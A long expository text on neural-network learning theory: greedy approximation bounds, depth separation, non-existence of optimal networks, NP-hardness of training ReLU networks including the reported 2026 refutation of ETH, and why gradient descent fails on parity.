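Bach's results cover targets that are only Lipschitz, meaning that their rate of change is bounded. Here the total weight plays the role of C. Bach proves that a total weight of δ is enough for an error of order δ^(−2/(d+1)), up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the guaranteed error requires multiplying the weight by 2^((d+1)/2), which is 4 for three inputs and about 1,400 for twenty. If the target depends on the input only through its projection on a few unknown directions, the number of those directions replaces d in the exponent of Bach's bounds for learning from data, provided that one can compute the best network.

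### Adding one neuron at a time

Sampling shows that a good network exists somewhere in a space of thousands of weights. Lee Jones, and then Barron, showed that one can also build it greedily, adding one neuron at a time and never changing the hidden weights of the earlier ones. At each step the new network is

α × (old network) + (1 − α) × g,

where g is a single neuron, scaled to have size at most b = 2rC, and both α and g are chosen to make the error as small as possible.

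Let e be the squared error before the step. The target (less its value at 0) is an average of such neurons. If we average the new squared error over them, the cross terms cancel and what remains is at most α²e + (1 − α)²b². Some neuron does at least as well as the average. Putting α = b²/(b² + e) then gives

1/e_new ≥ 1/e + 1/b².

Every added neuron raises the reciprocal of the error by at least 1/b², so after m neurons the error is at most b²/m. For rC = 1 and m = 400, this bound is again 0.01. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, derives both arguments and describes the greedy one as a Frank–Wolfe optimisation method, which moves towards one corner of a convex set at a time.

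Barron allows an imperfect choice of g, as long as the error at each step exceeds the best possible error by no more than an amount that shrinks like 1/m². Each step still requires finding a nearly best neuron. With 20 inputs, this search covers about 22 numbers at a time instead of 8,800 at once, but Barron warns that the error surface for the new neuron is "still multimodal".

Bach analyses this step for ReLU networks. If we allow infinitely many neurons and cap their total weight, the training loss becomes convex in the mixture of neurons, so there are no spurious minima at that level. The Frank–Wolfe method then adds, at each step, the neuron whose output correlates most strongly with what the network still gets wrong. For residuals y₁, …, yₙ on the training inputs, it maximises

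|y₁ReLU(v·z₁) + … + yₙReLU(v·zₙ)|

over weight vectors v of bounded length, where zᵢ is the i-th input with a constant appended for the bias. After t steps the excess loss is of order 1/t. All the non-convexity is now in that maximisation.

A local search for the neuron that correlates best with the residuals can fail with only two data points. Let x = +1 have residual 1 and x = −1 have residual 2, and consider neurons ReLU(wx) with |w| ≤ 1. The correlation is w for positive w and 2|w| for negative w. A local search that starts at w = 0.1 climbs to w = 1 and stops with a correlation of 1, although w = −1 has a correlation of 2. With one input we can try both signs of w, but with many inputs there are too many patterns of which data points turn the neuron on. Bach notes that the problem is NP-hard, even if we only want a neuron within a constant factor of the best. Bach tried convex relaxations,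 found none strong enough to give a polynomial-time algorithm with the same statistical guarantees, and left open whether such an algorithm exists.

More recent work on greedy methods has the same gap. *Orthogonal greedy algorithm for linear operator learning with shallow neural network* (2025) replaces an exhaustive search over a grid of neurons, which it calls computationally prohibitive in high dimension, with a search over randomly drawn candidates. The rate still holds if the chosen candidate always has at least a fixed fraction of the best possible correlation. That condition is hard to meet with many inputs, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any particular good one. *Resolution-Consistent Greedy Neural Approximation on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) states that its "dimension-free" guarantee concerns statistical complexity, not computation, and its proof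 does not cover ReLU.

Gradient descent differs from this greedy method because it starts with all its neurons in place and moves them together. The greedy theorem therefore does not establish whether gradient descent will succeed or fail, and there are Barron functions on which gradient training is provably slow. Barron wrote in 1993 that the result had avoided the curse of dimensionality in accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity".

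### A target that needs exponentially many neurons

For some targets, no two-layer network of reasonable width is a good approximation, so no search could find one. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) constructs an input distribution and a target with values between −2 and 2 for every sufficiently large input dimension d. A network with two hidden layers, each of width proportional to d^(19/4), computes the target exactly. But every two-layer network of width at most c·e^(cd) has an average squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. Doubling d multiplies the width of the deeper network by about 27, while it roughly squares the width that a two-layer network must exceed to get its error below c.

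The target is close to a function of |x| alone. A second hidden layer makes such functions easy to approximate. The first layer approximates the squares xᵢ², and the second applies a function of one variable to their sum, |x|².

The proof that one hidden layer fails uses the Fourier transform. Each neuron varies in only one direction, so its transform is zero except on one line through the origin, and the transform of a network with m neurons is zero except on m such lines. Eldan and Shamir chose an input distribution that in effect thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. Far from the origin, m tubes cover only a fraction of about m·e^(−d) of a sphere. The target's transform is spread nearly evenly in all directions, with a substantial part of its mass far from the origin. Unless m is exponentially large, most of that mass lies outside the tubes, where the network's transform is zero.

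This argument doesn't restrict the size of the weights, and it works for ReLU, sigmoid and step activations. The failure is entirely approximation error, so neither more data nor a better optimiser will fix it. The training loss can still be zero, because the construction of Hornik and colleagues fits n examples exactly with n neurons. If n grows only polynomially in d, such a network can fit every example and still have a population loss of at least c. For the network with two hidden layers, the theorem again shows only that suitable weights exist.

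### When no best network exists

So far a "best network of width m" has seemed a harmless idea. It sometimes refers to nothing. Take the step function that is 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0, and the two-neuron network

f_k(x) = k·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/k)),

which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/k. The two functions differ only on that stretch, where the squared difference is (1 − kx)², and its integral is 1/(3k). We can therefore get as close to the step as we like by increasing k. But a ReLU network is continuous, so no network equals the step. The lowest possible error is zero, and no setting of the weights attains it.

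Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that a best network can fail to exist under squared error for every activation in common use and every fixed architecture, apart from trivially narrow ones. They also proved that the weights must then grow without bound as the error approaches its lowest possible value. Networks whose weights stay within a fixed bound form a compact set, so any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to another such network. If the weights stayed bounded while the error approached its lowest value, that limit would be a best network, which does not exist. Bounding the weights guarantees a best network, but its error on the step function is positive.

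Gradient training therefore has no minimum to reach. Suppose training adjusts only k. The loss is 1/(3k) and its derivative is −1/(3k²), so gradient flow from k₀ gives k³ = k₀³ + t at time t. The loss tends to zero, but only like t^(−1/3), and every tenfold reduction takes about a thousand times as long as the one before. Training slows because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, not because of a spurious minimum, so a nearly zero gradient here doesn't mean that a minimum is near. Larger steps don't always help. If training also adjusts the position of the ramp, the second derivative of the loss in that direction is 2k near the best position, and gradient descent becomes unstable there once its step size exceeds 1/k.

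With ReLU and a continuous target, a best network rarely fails to exist. Dereich and Kassing (2023), in *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation*, proved that a best two-layer ReLU network exists at every width if the target is continuous and the inputs have a continuous density that is positive exactly on a bounded convex region. The theorem does not cover the step or classification labels that jump at a boundary, because they are discontinuous. With logistic or tanh activations, there is in general no best network even when the target is a polynomial. The mechanism is the same as for the three exponential neurons that approach x² by taking differences of ever larger numbers.

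A finite training set does not rule it out either, even for ReLU. Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, gave six examples with two inputs and two outputs that a network with two hidden neurons can fit arbitrarily well but never exactly. Five inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0, at x₁ = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, with labels (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−4, 0). The sixth is (1, 1), with label (0, 1). One family of networks that approaches a perfect fit has the neurons

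u = ReLU(x₁ + (k − 2)x₂) and v = ReLU(2 − x₁ + kx₂)

and the outputs v − u − 2 and v/k. The first output is right on all six examples. The second is off by at most 4/k, and the summed squared error is 31/k², which vanishes only as k goes to infinity. Wide networks escape the problem, because a network with enough neurons to fit every example has a best setting with zero loss. Lim and colleagues could not show that such failures have positive probability for ReLU, though they did show it for tanh and the logistic function.

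Diverging weights also undermine proofs about training. As Dereich and Kassing point out, many convergence theorems assume that the weights stay bounded during training. When no best network exists, any run whose loss approaches the lowest possible value violates that assumption. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also concludes that, for the population loss, one must expect the weights to grow without limit.

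Even where a best network exists, a network with a small error can have weights far from the best ones. A tent-shaped bump of height 1/k whose sides have slope k is almost zero everywhere when k is large, yet a network of fixed width needs large weights to produce that slope, while the zero function can be produced with all weights zero. Petersen and colleagues prove that this mismatch between functions and weights occurs for all the usual activations. They note that it could slow training, because gradient steps are small when the loss is already small. A network whose weights are far from the best ones may then take very long to reach them, even on a loss without spurious minima.

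## Proofs that finding the best weights is hard in the worst case

Even when a best network exists and its weights are moderate, some algorithm still has to find it. Gradient descent might miss it where a cleverer method would not, so complexity theorists consider all algorithms at once. They state training as a yes-or-no problem:

Given n examples with d inputs each, a width m and a target loss γ, do any weights give a two-layer network of width m a training loss of at most γ?

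A method that always found the best weights would also answer this question, since one could compute the loss of the resulting network and compare it with γ. Finding the best weights is therefore at least as hard as answering the question.

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of its input, whatever the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can efficiently check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

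Proofs that training is NP-hard use a reduction, an efficient procedure that turns every instance of a known hard problem into a data set. A common starting point is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for N variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. The network must be able to fit the resulting data if and only if all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

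### From threshold units to ReLUs

Stephen Judd, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, and Nimrod Megiddo published the first hardness proofs in 1988. Their networks consist of discrete units such as threshold units, which are neurons with a step activation. Training is hard even for very simple networks. According to *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian, Sommer and Sorge, 2026), Judd's result holds for planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing connections, and Blum and Rivest's holds for networks of constant internal width.

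Later papers sometimes credited Blum and Rivest with proving that training ReLU networks is hard too. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, wrote that they did not see how to derive this from the result for threshold units, and ReLU networks needed separate proofs. One direction of a reduction is easy. A steep ramp made of two ReLUs matches a threshold unit on any finite set of points, so 2m ReLUs can fit any data that m threshold units can. But 2m ReLUs can also fit data that m threshold units cannot, so an unsatisfiable formula might still give data that the ReLU network fits.

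### One neuron, then two

If some w makes a single neuron without a bias, f(x) = ReLU(w·x), fit all the examples exactly, linear programming can find such a w in polynomial time. An example with a positive label y requires w·x = y, and an example with label 0 requires w·x ≤ 0, so all the constraints on w are linear.

With noisy labels, no w meets all the conditions, so even the best w violates some of them. Goel and colleagues proved that finding the best w is NP-hard, and Santanu Dey and co-workers proved it independently. The problem would be convex if we knew which examples turn the neuron on, but there are many possible on–off patterns.

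The number of patterns depends mostly on the number of inputs, because hyperplanes can split n points with d inputs in at most about nᵈ ways. For 100 points and two inputs there are at most about 10,000 patterns, and a computer can try them all. For 100 points and twenty inputs the limit is about 10²¹. In 2018 Raman Arora and co-workers turned this enumeration into an exact training algorithm, whose running time for a network of width m is proportional to 2ᵐnᵈᵐ times a polynomial. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton pointed out and repaired a gap in the counting argument. Exact training therefore takes polynomial time when both the width and the number of inputs are fixed, but with three neurons and ten inputs the polynomial has degree 30 or more.

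Goel and colleagues proved that, for every fixed width m ≥ 2, training is NP-hard even on realisable data, meaning data that a teacher network of the same width as the student fits perfectly. The problem stays hard if the teacher's output weights are all positive and the student's may have either sign.

These results also rule out many efficient approximation algorithms. On realisable data the lowest loss is zero, so an algorithm that came within any constant factor of it would have to find a perfect fit. For a single neuron with noisy labels, Goel and colleagues proved that approximating the lowest loss is NP-hard even when the allowed factor grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the data size.

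### Settling for a loss within ε of the best

The other kind of approximation allows a fixed amount of extra loss, ε. It makes sense only if the scale of the data is fixed, since multiplying all the labels by ten multiplies the squared loss by a hundred. Goel and colleagues therefore limit the hidden weight vectors to length 1 and the labels to the range from −m to m. They give a randomised algorithm that comes within ε of the best loss in time

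2^(O(m⁵/ε²)) × a polynomial in n and d.

The O hides a constant factor. For a fixed width and a fixed ε, the bound is polynomial in the number of examples and inputs, so rough training of a narrow network is not NP-hard unless P = NP. The bound grows steeply as ε shrinks. For one neuron, ignoring the constant, it includes a factor of 2⁴ = 16 at ε = 0.5 and 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, at ε = 0.1. On realisable data, the exponent is m³/ε up to logarithmic factors, which reduces the factor at ε = 0.1 to roughly 2¹⁰.

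Under two assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, Goel and colleagues also showed that no algorithm could do much better, because the exponent in the running time must grow like 1/ε² for one neuron with noisy labels, and like 1/ε for two or more neurons on realisable data.

The first of these bounds separated proper from improper learning. A proper learner must return a network from the family it is learning, here a single ReLU, while an improper learner may return any function that predicts well. Surbhi Goel and co-workers had earlier found an improper algorithm for one ReLU whose running time has exponent 1/ε, so improper learning appeared to be provably faster than proper learning. The distinction matters for neural networks because a wide student trained on the labels of a narrow teacher is an improper learner of the narrow family.

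If training is hard, so is proper learning. When the inputs are drawn uniformly from the data points of a hard training problem, the population loss equals the training loss, so a proper learner that worked for every distribution would solve the training problem. This argument doesn't apply to improper learners. A proof of hardness for them that rested only on P ≠ NP would imply that the polynomial hierarchy (a tower of complexity classes above NP) collapses, which few theorists believe. Hardness proofs for improper learning rely instead on assumptions about random instances.

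### How a formula becomes a data set

Goel and colleagues' proof requires the number of inputs to grow with the size of the problem. Froese and Hertrich (2024) removed that requirement in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proving that training is NP-hard with two inputs and target loss zero, as long as the width can grow. Their reduction starts from a variant of 3-SAT in which no variable is negated and the task is to make exactly one variable in each clause true.

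The building block is a function that they call a levee. Write t = x₂ − s·x₁. The levee with slope s is

ReLU(t + 2) − ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2).

This function equals 1 on the strip where |t| ≤ 1 and 0 where |t| ≥ 2, with ramps in between. It uses four neurons. The direction of the strip can encode a choice, for example one slope for "true" and another for "false".

The data points have to force the network to build levees and limit the directions of those levees. Thirteen points on the vertical axis have labels that follow a levee's cross-section, from 0 up to 1 and back to 0, which takes four bends. Each neuron bends along one straight line, which crosses the axis at most once. We place several such groups of points far apart and allow a total of four neurons per group, so each group must use exactly four. Nine more points on each of two vertical lines close to the axis keep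 the levee straight and its slope within a given range.

That still leaves a continuum of slopes. Suppose we want to allow only slopes 0 and 1, and we add the point (4, 2) with label 0. This point has t = 2 for slope 0 and t = −2 for slope 1, so it lies on the outer edge of both levees, and both output 0 there. A levee with slope ½ has t = 0 at that point and wrongly outputs 1, and every other slope between 0 and 1 also gives an output above 0. A second point, at (−4, −2), does the same on the other side. With more than two permitted slopes, each neighbouring pair needs its own two points. Froese and Hertrich prove that any function with only four bending lines that fits all the points is one of the permitted levees.

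The formula can then be encoded using data points where two levees cross. Each variable gets a levee with two permitted slopes, one for true and one for false. Each clause gets a levee with three permitted slopes, one for each variable that could be the true one. For every variable in a clause, we add a data point with label 1 where the clause's levee for that variable would cross the variable's "false" levee. The slopes and positions can be chosen so that no third levee passes through this point. The network's output is the sum of its levees, so fitting the point requires exactly one of the two levees to be present. A clause can therefore select a variable if and only if that variable is true. Since each clause selects exactly one of its variables, exactly one variable in each clause is true.

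For a formula with three variables and one clause, this construction uses four levees, 16 neurons and 137 data points. A network of width 16 fits the points exactly if and only if the formula has a solution. This formula is easy to solve, but the construction grows only in proportion to the formula's size, so an efficient method for finding the best weights on all such data sets would also efficiently solve the 3-SAT variant, and therefore every problem in NP.

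Adding inputs that are always zero extends the result to any d ≥ 2. The width has to grow with the formula, because the enumeration algorithm takes polynomial time for two inputs and a fixed width. Froese and Hertrich also showed that the power of n in the running time has to grow with d even when the width is fixed at four and the target loss is zero. This result relies on a standard assumption about the problem of finding k mutually connected vertices (a clique) in a graph. If the fitting function is convex and the loss is zero, they give an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(m²d)) times a polynomial.

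### Real numbers, bits and coarse weights

Checking a proposed solution requires writing down its weights, which are real numbers and can have infinitely many digits. As Froese and Hertrich recount, Daniel Bertschinger and co-workers proved that training two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Complexity theorists believe this problem is harder than anything in NP.

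*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) restricts the weights to fractions whose length in bits is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, since computers store finite strings of bits. Under that restriction, training ReLU networks is NP-complete at any depth, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. The restriction therefore removes the extra difficulty of the real-valued problem but leaves it NP-hard. For deep networks with a polynomial activation such as t², training remains harder than NP (under standard assumptions) even with finite precision, because squaring can double the number of digits at every layer.

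Coarser weights don't make the search easier either. Ganian and colleagues studied quantised networks, whose data, weights and biases all come from a small set of integers. If the only values are 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether a single ReLU without a hidden layer can fit every example, whereas linear programming solves this problem for real weights. They also proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and two inputs. Two binary inputs allow only four different input points, so the hardness must come from having many outputs.

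In another version of the training problem, the input includes a list of permitted weights. Doron-Arad (2024), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, proved that this version is NP-hard even with a single data point, and also with a single hidden neuron. Extra width no longer guarantees a fit, since a network whose only permitted weight is 0 can't output 2, however wide it is. Doron-Arad cautions that these hardness results have no direct implication for practical quantisation, where engineers, not an adversary, choose the permitted values.

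### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

All the NP-hardness results above depend only on P ≠ NP, which was still open in November 2026 (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*). The sharper statements about running time depend on stronger assumptions. Many use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables takes time at least 2^(cN) in the worst case.

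In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the running time of the new algorithm as

2^(O(N log log N / √log N))

times a polynomial. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than N, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. The computer-checked proof has a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, which also has a computer-checked proof.

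The lower bound of Goel and colleagues for realisable data, with exponent 1/ε, assumes Gap-ETH, a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under Gap-ETH, it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would also distinguish them, so if ETH is false, Gap-ETH is false too.

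The bound with exponent 1/ε² rests on a hypothesis that Goel and colleagues introduced themselves. It concerns the task of choosing κ vertices with as many connections among them as possible, in a graph with N vertices that each have at most a fixed number of neighbours. The hypothesis is that, for any constant C, no algorithm with running time below some exponential 2^(δN) can distinguish graphs in which the best choice has at least ℓ connections from graphs in which it has fewer than ℓ/C.

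This hypothesis also appears to be false, though this is an inference from the following argument. One true-or-false variable per vertex marks whether that vertex is chosen. The graph has only a constant multiple of N connections, so a circuit with a constant multiple of N gates can check which connections have both ends chosen, count them, count the chosen vertices, and compare the totals with ℓ and κ. A standard translation turns the circuit into a 3-SAT formula whose size is also proportional to N. The new algorithms then solve the problem exactly in subexponential time, which is a stronger result than the one the hypothesis rules out.

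Two recent papers draw similar conclusions for related problems. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, observes that the refutations also overturn a hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible in a sparse formula, and points to the same circuit translation. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists a broad class of problems that become solvable in subexponential time, including finding large sets of vertices with no edges between them.

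Because they rely on a false premise, the proofs no longer establish that the exponent must grow like 1/ε² or that proper learning of one ReLU is harder than improper learning. The lower bounds could still be true, and the refutations don't by themselves yield a faster way to train a ReLU.

A weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, could restore part of this. Under it, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L, so they are consistent with the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounds based on ETH survive under this hypothesis with a small loss in the exponent. It also shows that a version of the gap problem remains hard under the hypothesis.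 No algorithm running in time 2^(M^0.99) can tell satisfiable formulas with M clauses from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses.

Applying the reduction of Goel and colleagues to this should restore nearly all of the bound for realisable data. It would rule out an exponent of (1/ε)^0.99 but not one of (1/ε)/log(1/ε). This is also an inference, and it requires the reduction to turn a formula of size M into a training problem with 1/ε proportional to M, as the original bound also required.

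For the densest-subgraph problem, Brunner and colleagues recover only the result that polynomial-time algorithms cannot approximate it well. The bound with exponent 1/ε² remains unproved because it would require hardness even against algorithms that run in nearly exponential time. Theorists disagree about whether an equivalent form of the substitute hypothesis is reasonable, according to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), whose own accuracy bounds lost their support in the same way.

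The refutation of ETH also weakens the lower bound in terms of the number of inputs, d. ETH had implied that no algorithm trains a single ReLU on noisy data in time g(d)·n^(o(d)) for any function g, so the power d in the enumeration algorithm was essentially the best possible. Without ETH, we know only that the power must grow with d at some rate. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a newer hypothesis, due to Stefan Szeider, about cliques in graphs whose vertices form a k × k grid. Like ETH, it implies that no algorithm finds a k-clique among n vertices in time F(k)·n^(o(k)). The bound for one ReLU should follow from it if the reduction starts from cliques and keeps d proportional to k, but this is again an inference. The refutation also removes the support for Doron-Arad's bound for discrete weights, which is in terms of the width.

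None of this speeds up training in practice. Szeider computed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin lowered the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods to about 2⁴²⁰ clauses in the most favourable case, where there are as many clauses as variables. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

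### What worst-case hardness can and cannot show

If P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic training method finds the best weights on every data set. Gradient descent starts from random weights, so extending this result to it requires the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently either. Under that assumption, gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps fails to find the best weights on some data sets, whatever the step size or starting distribution.

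The data sets in the proofs are very unusual, though. In the construction with levees, every point is placed to rule out some unwanted choice of slope, and the labels encode a logical formula. Photographs and random samples have no such design. The theorems therefore don't rule out an algorithm that fails on every data set encoding a hard formula but succeeds on all the data anyone actually collects. Froese and Hertrich similarly point out that making assumptions about the data distribution or allowing improper learning can often overcome such hardness. Some targets are hard to learn even from random data, but the proofs use other methods.

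The theorems also concern a fixed width that is small compared with the number of examples. The levee construction allows one neuron for every eight or nine examples. If there are as many neurons as examples, and the inputs are distinct, an exact fit is easy to find even with random hidden weights. One method draws hidden neurons with random weights and biases, keeps each one whose outputs on the n examples are not a linear combination of the outputs already kept, and stops at n neurons. Solving n linear equations in n unknowns then gives the output weights. A convex reformulation of training also avoids the hardness by allowing a large width.

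Hardness at widths in between is less clear. The NP-hardness result for realisable data covers a student as wide as its teacher, but not one ten times as wide. The wider student has an easier task because a much larger set of networks can fit the data. In practice people usually care about this easier task, because they choose the width and rarely need the narrowest network that fits.

Worst-case hardness does not determine whether gradient descent will fail. Gradient descent often fails on the two-point example, even though trying the few on–off patterns solves it. A family of problems can also be NP-hard although gradient descent succeeds on most of its members. We therefore cannot infer from an NP-hardness proof how often training fails on a particular task, or whether it stops at a spurious minimum, stalls near a saddle or takes too long.

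The hardness proof is mainly useful as a check on positive results. If a theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss in polynomial time, it must contain an assumption that the levee data violate, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. That assumption could be random inputs, a restricted kind of target or a width comparable to the number of examples. How much the theorem explains about ordinary training depends on whether ordinary data and networks satisfy that assumption.

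## Functions a network can represent but gradient training cannot learn

Froese and Hertrich placed their data points one by one to make training hard. Gradient training also fails on some problems with random inputs, even when a small network with small weights computes the target exactly. The standard example is parity. An input is a string of d bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is 1 if the number of ones in a fixed subset S of the positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner sees labelled examples but does not know S.

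### A network for parity

Write s for the number of ones in S. It is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight 1 on the positions in S and 0 on the others, so a neuron can compute ReLU(s − c) for any constant c. For a subset of three positions, parity is

f(x) = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2).

This gives 0 at s = 0, 1 at s = 1, 2 − 2 = 0 at s = 2, and 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 at s = 3. As a function of s the network is a zigzag, and each further position in S needs one more bend. A subset of k positions therefore takes k neurons, with output weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives k as the minimum width.

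With 100 input bits, 100 neurons are enough to represent the target exactly for any subset, without exponential width or diverging weights.

For convenience, we now write the label as χ_S(x) = (−1)^s, which is 1 when the count s is even and −1 when it is odd. The network 1 − 2f computes this label.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the subset

Take the population loss ½E[(f(x) − χ_S(x))²], where E is the average over all 2ᵈ inputs and f is now any network in training. Let gⱼ(x) be the slope of the network's output with respect to its j-th weight. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is

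E[f·gⱼ] − E[χ_S·gⱼ].

The term E[f·gⱼ] is the same for every subset S, so gradient descent can learn about S only through E[χ_S·gⱼ]. This number is called the Fourier coefficient of gⱼ at S, because any function on bit strings can be written as a weighted sum of the functions χ_S, much as ordinary functions can be written as sums of waves.

Two different parities χ_S and χ_T are uncorrelated, because flipping a bit whose position is in exactly one of S and T reverses the sign of their product, so the product averages to zero. There are 2ᵈ parities, all of size 1, and the functions on d bits form a space of 2ᵈ dimensions, so the parities are a complete set of perpendicular axes for that space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of all the Fourier coefficients of g therefore add up to E[g²], which is known as Parseval's identity.

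With two bits we can check this by hand. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three inputs. Its coefficients are ¼ at the empty subset, −¼ at each single position and ¼ at the pair. Their squares add up to ¼, which is also the average of the function's square over the four inputs.

Dividing by the number of subsets gives the result we need. The mean square of E[χ_S·gⱼ] over all subsets is E[gⱼ²]/2ᵈ. Summed over all the weights, it is

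G² / 2ᵈ,

where G² is the average squared length of the list of slopes g₁, g₂, …. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved this as an upper bound for any collection of mutually uncorrelated targets, with the number of targets in place of 2ᵈ. It holds for any differentiable predictor, so a wider or deeper network doesn't escape it, and it also covers the usual classification losses.

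For d = 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically about G/2⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵ G. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so this part is usually lost to rounding. An average over n examples also has a random error of roughly G/√n, so detecting a signal of 10⁻¹⁵ G would take about 10³⁰ examples.

Without the subset-dependent part, gradient descent minimises ½E[f²] and so shrinks the output towards zero, where the loss is ½ and the predictions are no better than chance.

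### From one gradient to a whole run

The bound is an average over subsets at one fixed setting of the weights, so only a small fraction of subsets can have a noticeable effect on the gradient there. For d = 100, the fraction whose part of the gradient exceeds a millionth of G is at most about 10⁻¹⁸. The bound still allows a strong gradient near the right network for a particular S.

A run that ignores the labels and follows only the subset-free part of the gradient takes the same path for every S. In a million steps it passes a million points, so at most one subset in 10¹² has a noticeable effect along the way. If each computed gradient may be off by a millionth of G, then for all the other subsets a real run can follow this path and end at the same useless network. Ohad Shamir proved a theorem based on this kind of reasoning in 2016. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe it, a gradient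 method needs exponentially many steps if each gradient has an arbitrary error, even one much smaller than machine precision.

They also chose a random subset of the bits, drew random bit strings, and trained two-layer ReLU networks of width 10d with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At about d = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time, even though they had 300 neurons, ten times as many as the zigzag needs. The experiment doesn't show whether training would never succeed or would succeed after a billion steps, but the theory predicts no visible progress in either case, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

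The loss is almost flat over most of the weight space, and the slope that remains is nearly the same for every subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that spurious local minima and saddle points do not seem to cause the failure.

### The data are sufficient

A different algorithm solves the same problem easily. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns v₁, …, v_d, in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose d = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. The equations are

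v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

Subtracting the equation for 110 from the one for 111 gives v₃ = −1, which equals 1 modulo 2. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3.

When d = 100, a sample of 110 random examples determines the subset with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about a million elementary operations. A network that represents the function exists and a small sample identifies the subset, so the failure of gradient descent is optimisation error.

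But Gaussian elimination needs correct labels, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sum of 50 equations is wrong 32% of the time. Nobody knows an efficient method for large subsets with noisy labels, and Barak and colleagues report the common belief that finding k hidden positions from noisy labels takes time d^Ω(k), meaning at least d raised to some constant multiple of k. Gradient descent is therefore much further behind the best known method on clean parity data than on noisy data.

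### Small subsets

The bound G²/2ᵈ assumes that S could be any subset. If we know that S has three positions out of 30, there are 4,060 candidates instead of about a billion, and the bound allows a typical signal of up to G/64. This bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a signal exists.

Barak and colleagues calculated the signal for a simple case. Code each bit as 1 or −1, so that χ_S is the product of the bits in S. Take a single ReLU neuron with all d weights equal to 1, and the loss −y·f(x), which falls as the output agrees more with the label. The slope with respect to wᵢ is

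−E[χ_S · xᵢ · 1{x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0}],

where the last factor is 1 when the sum is not negative and 0 otherwise. Since xᵢ² = 1, multiplying χ_S by xᵢ removes position i from the product if it is there and adds it if it is not. The slope is therefore a Fourier coefficient of the last factor at k − 1 positions if i belongs to S and at k + 1 positions if it does not. These coefficients shrink as the number of positions grows, while k is small compared with d, so the weights in S get a bigger push.

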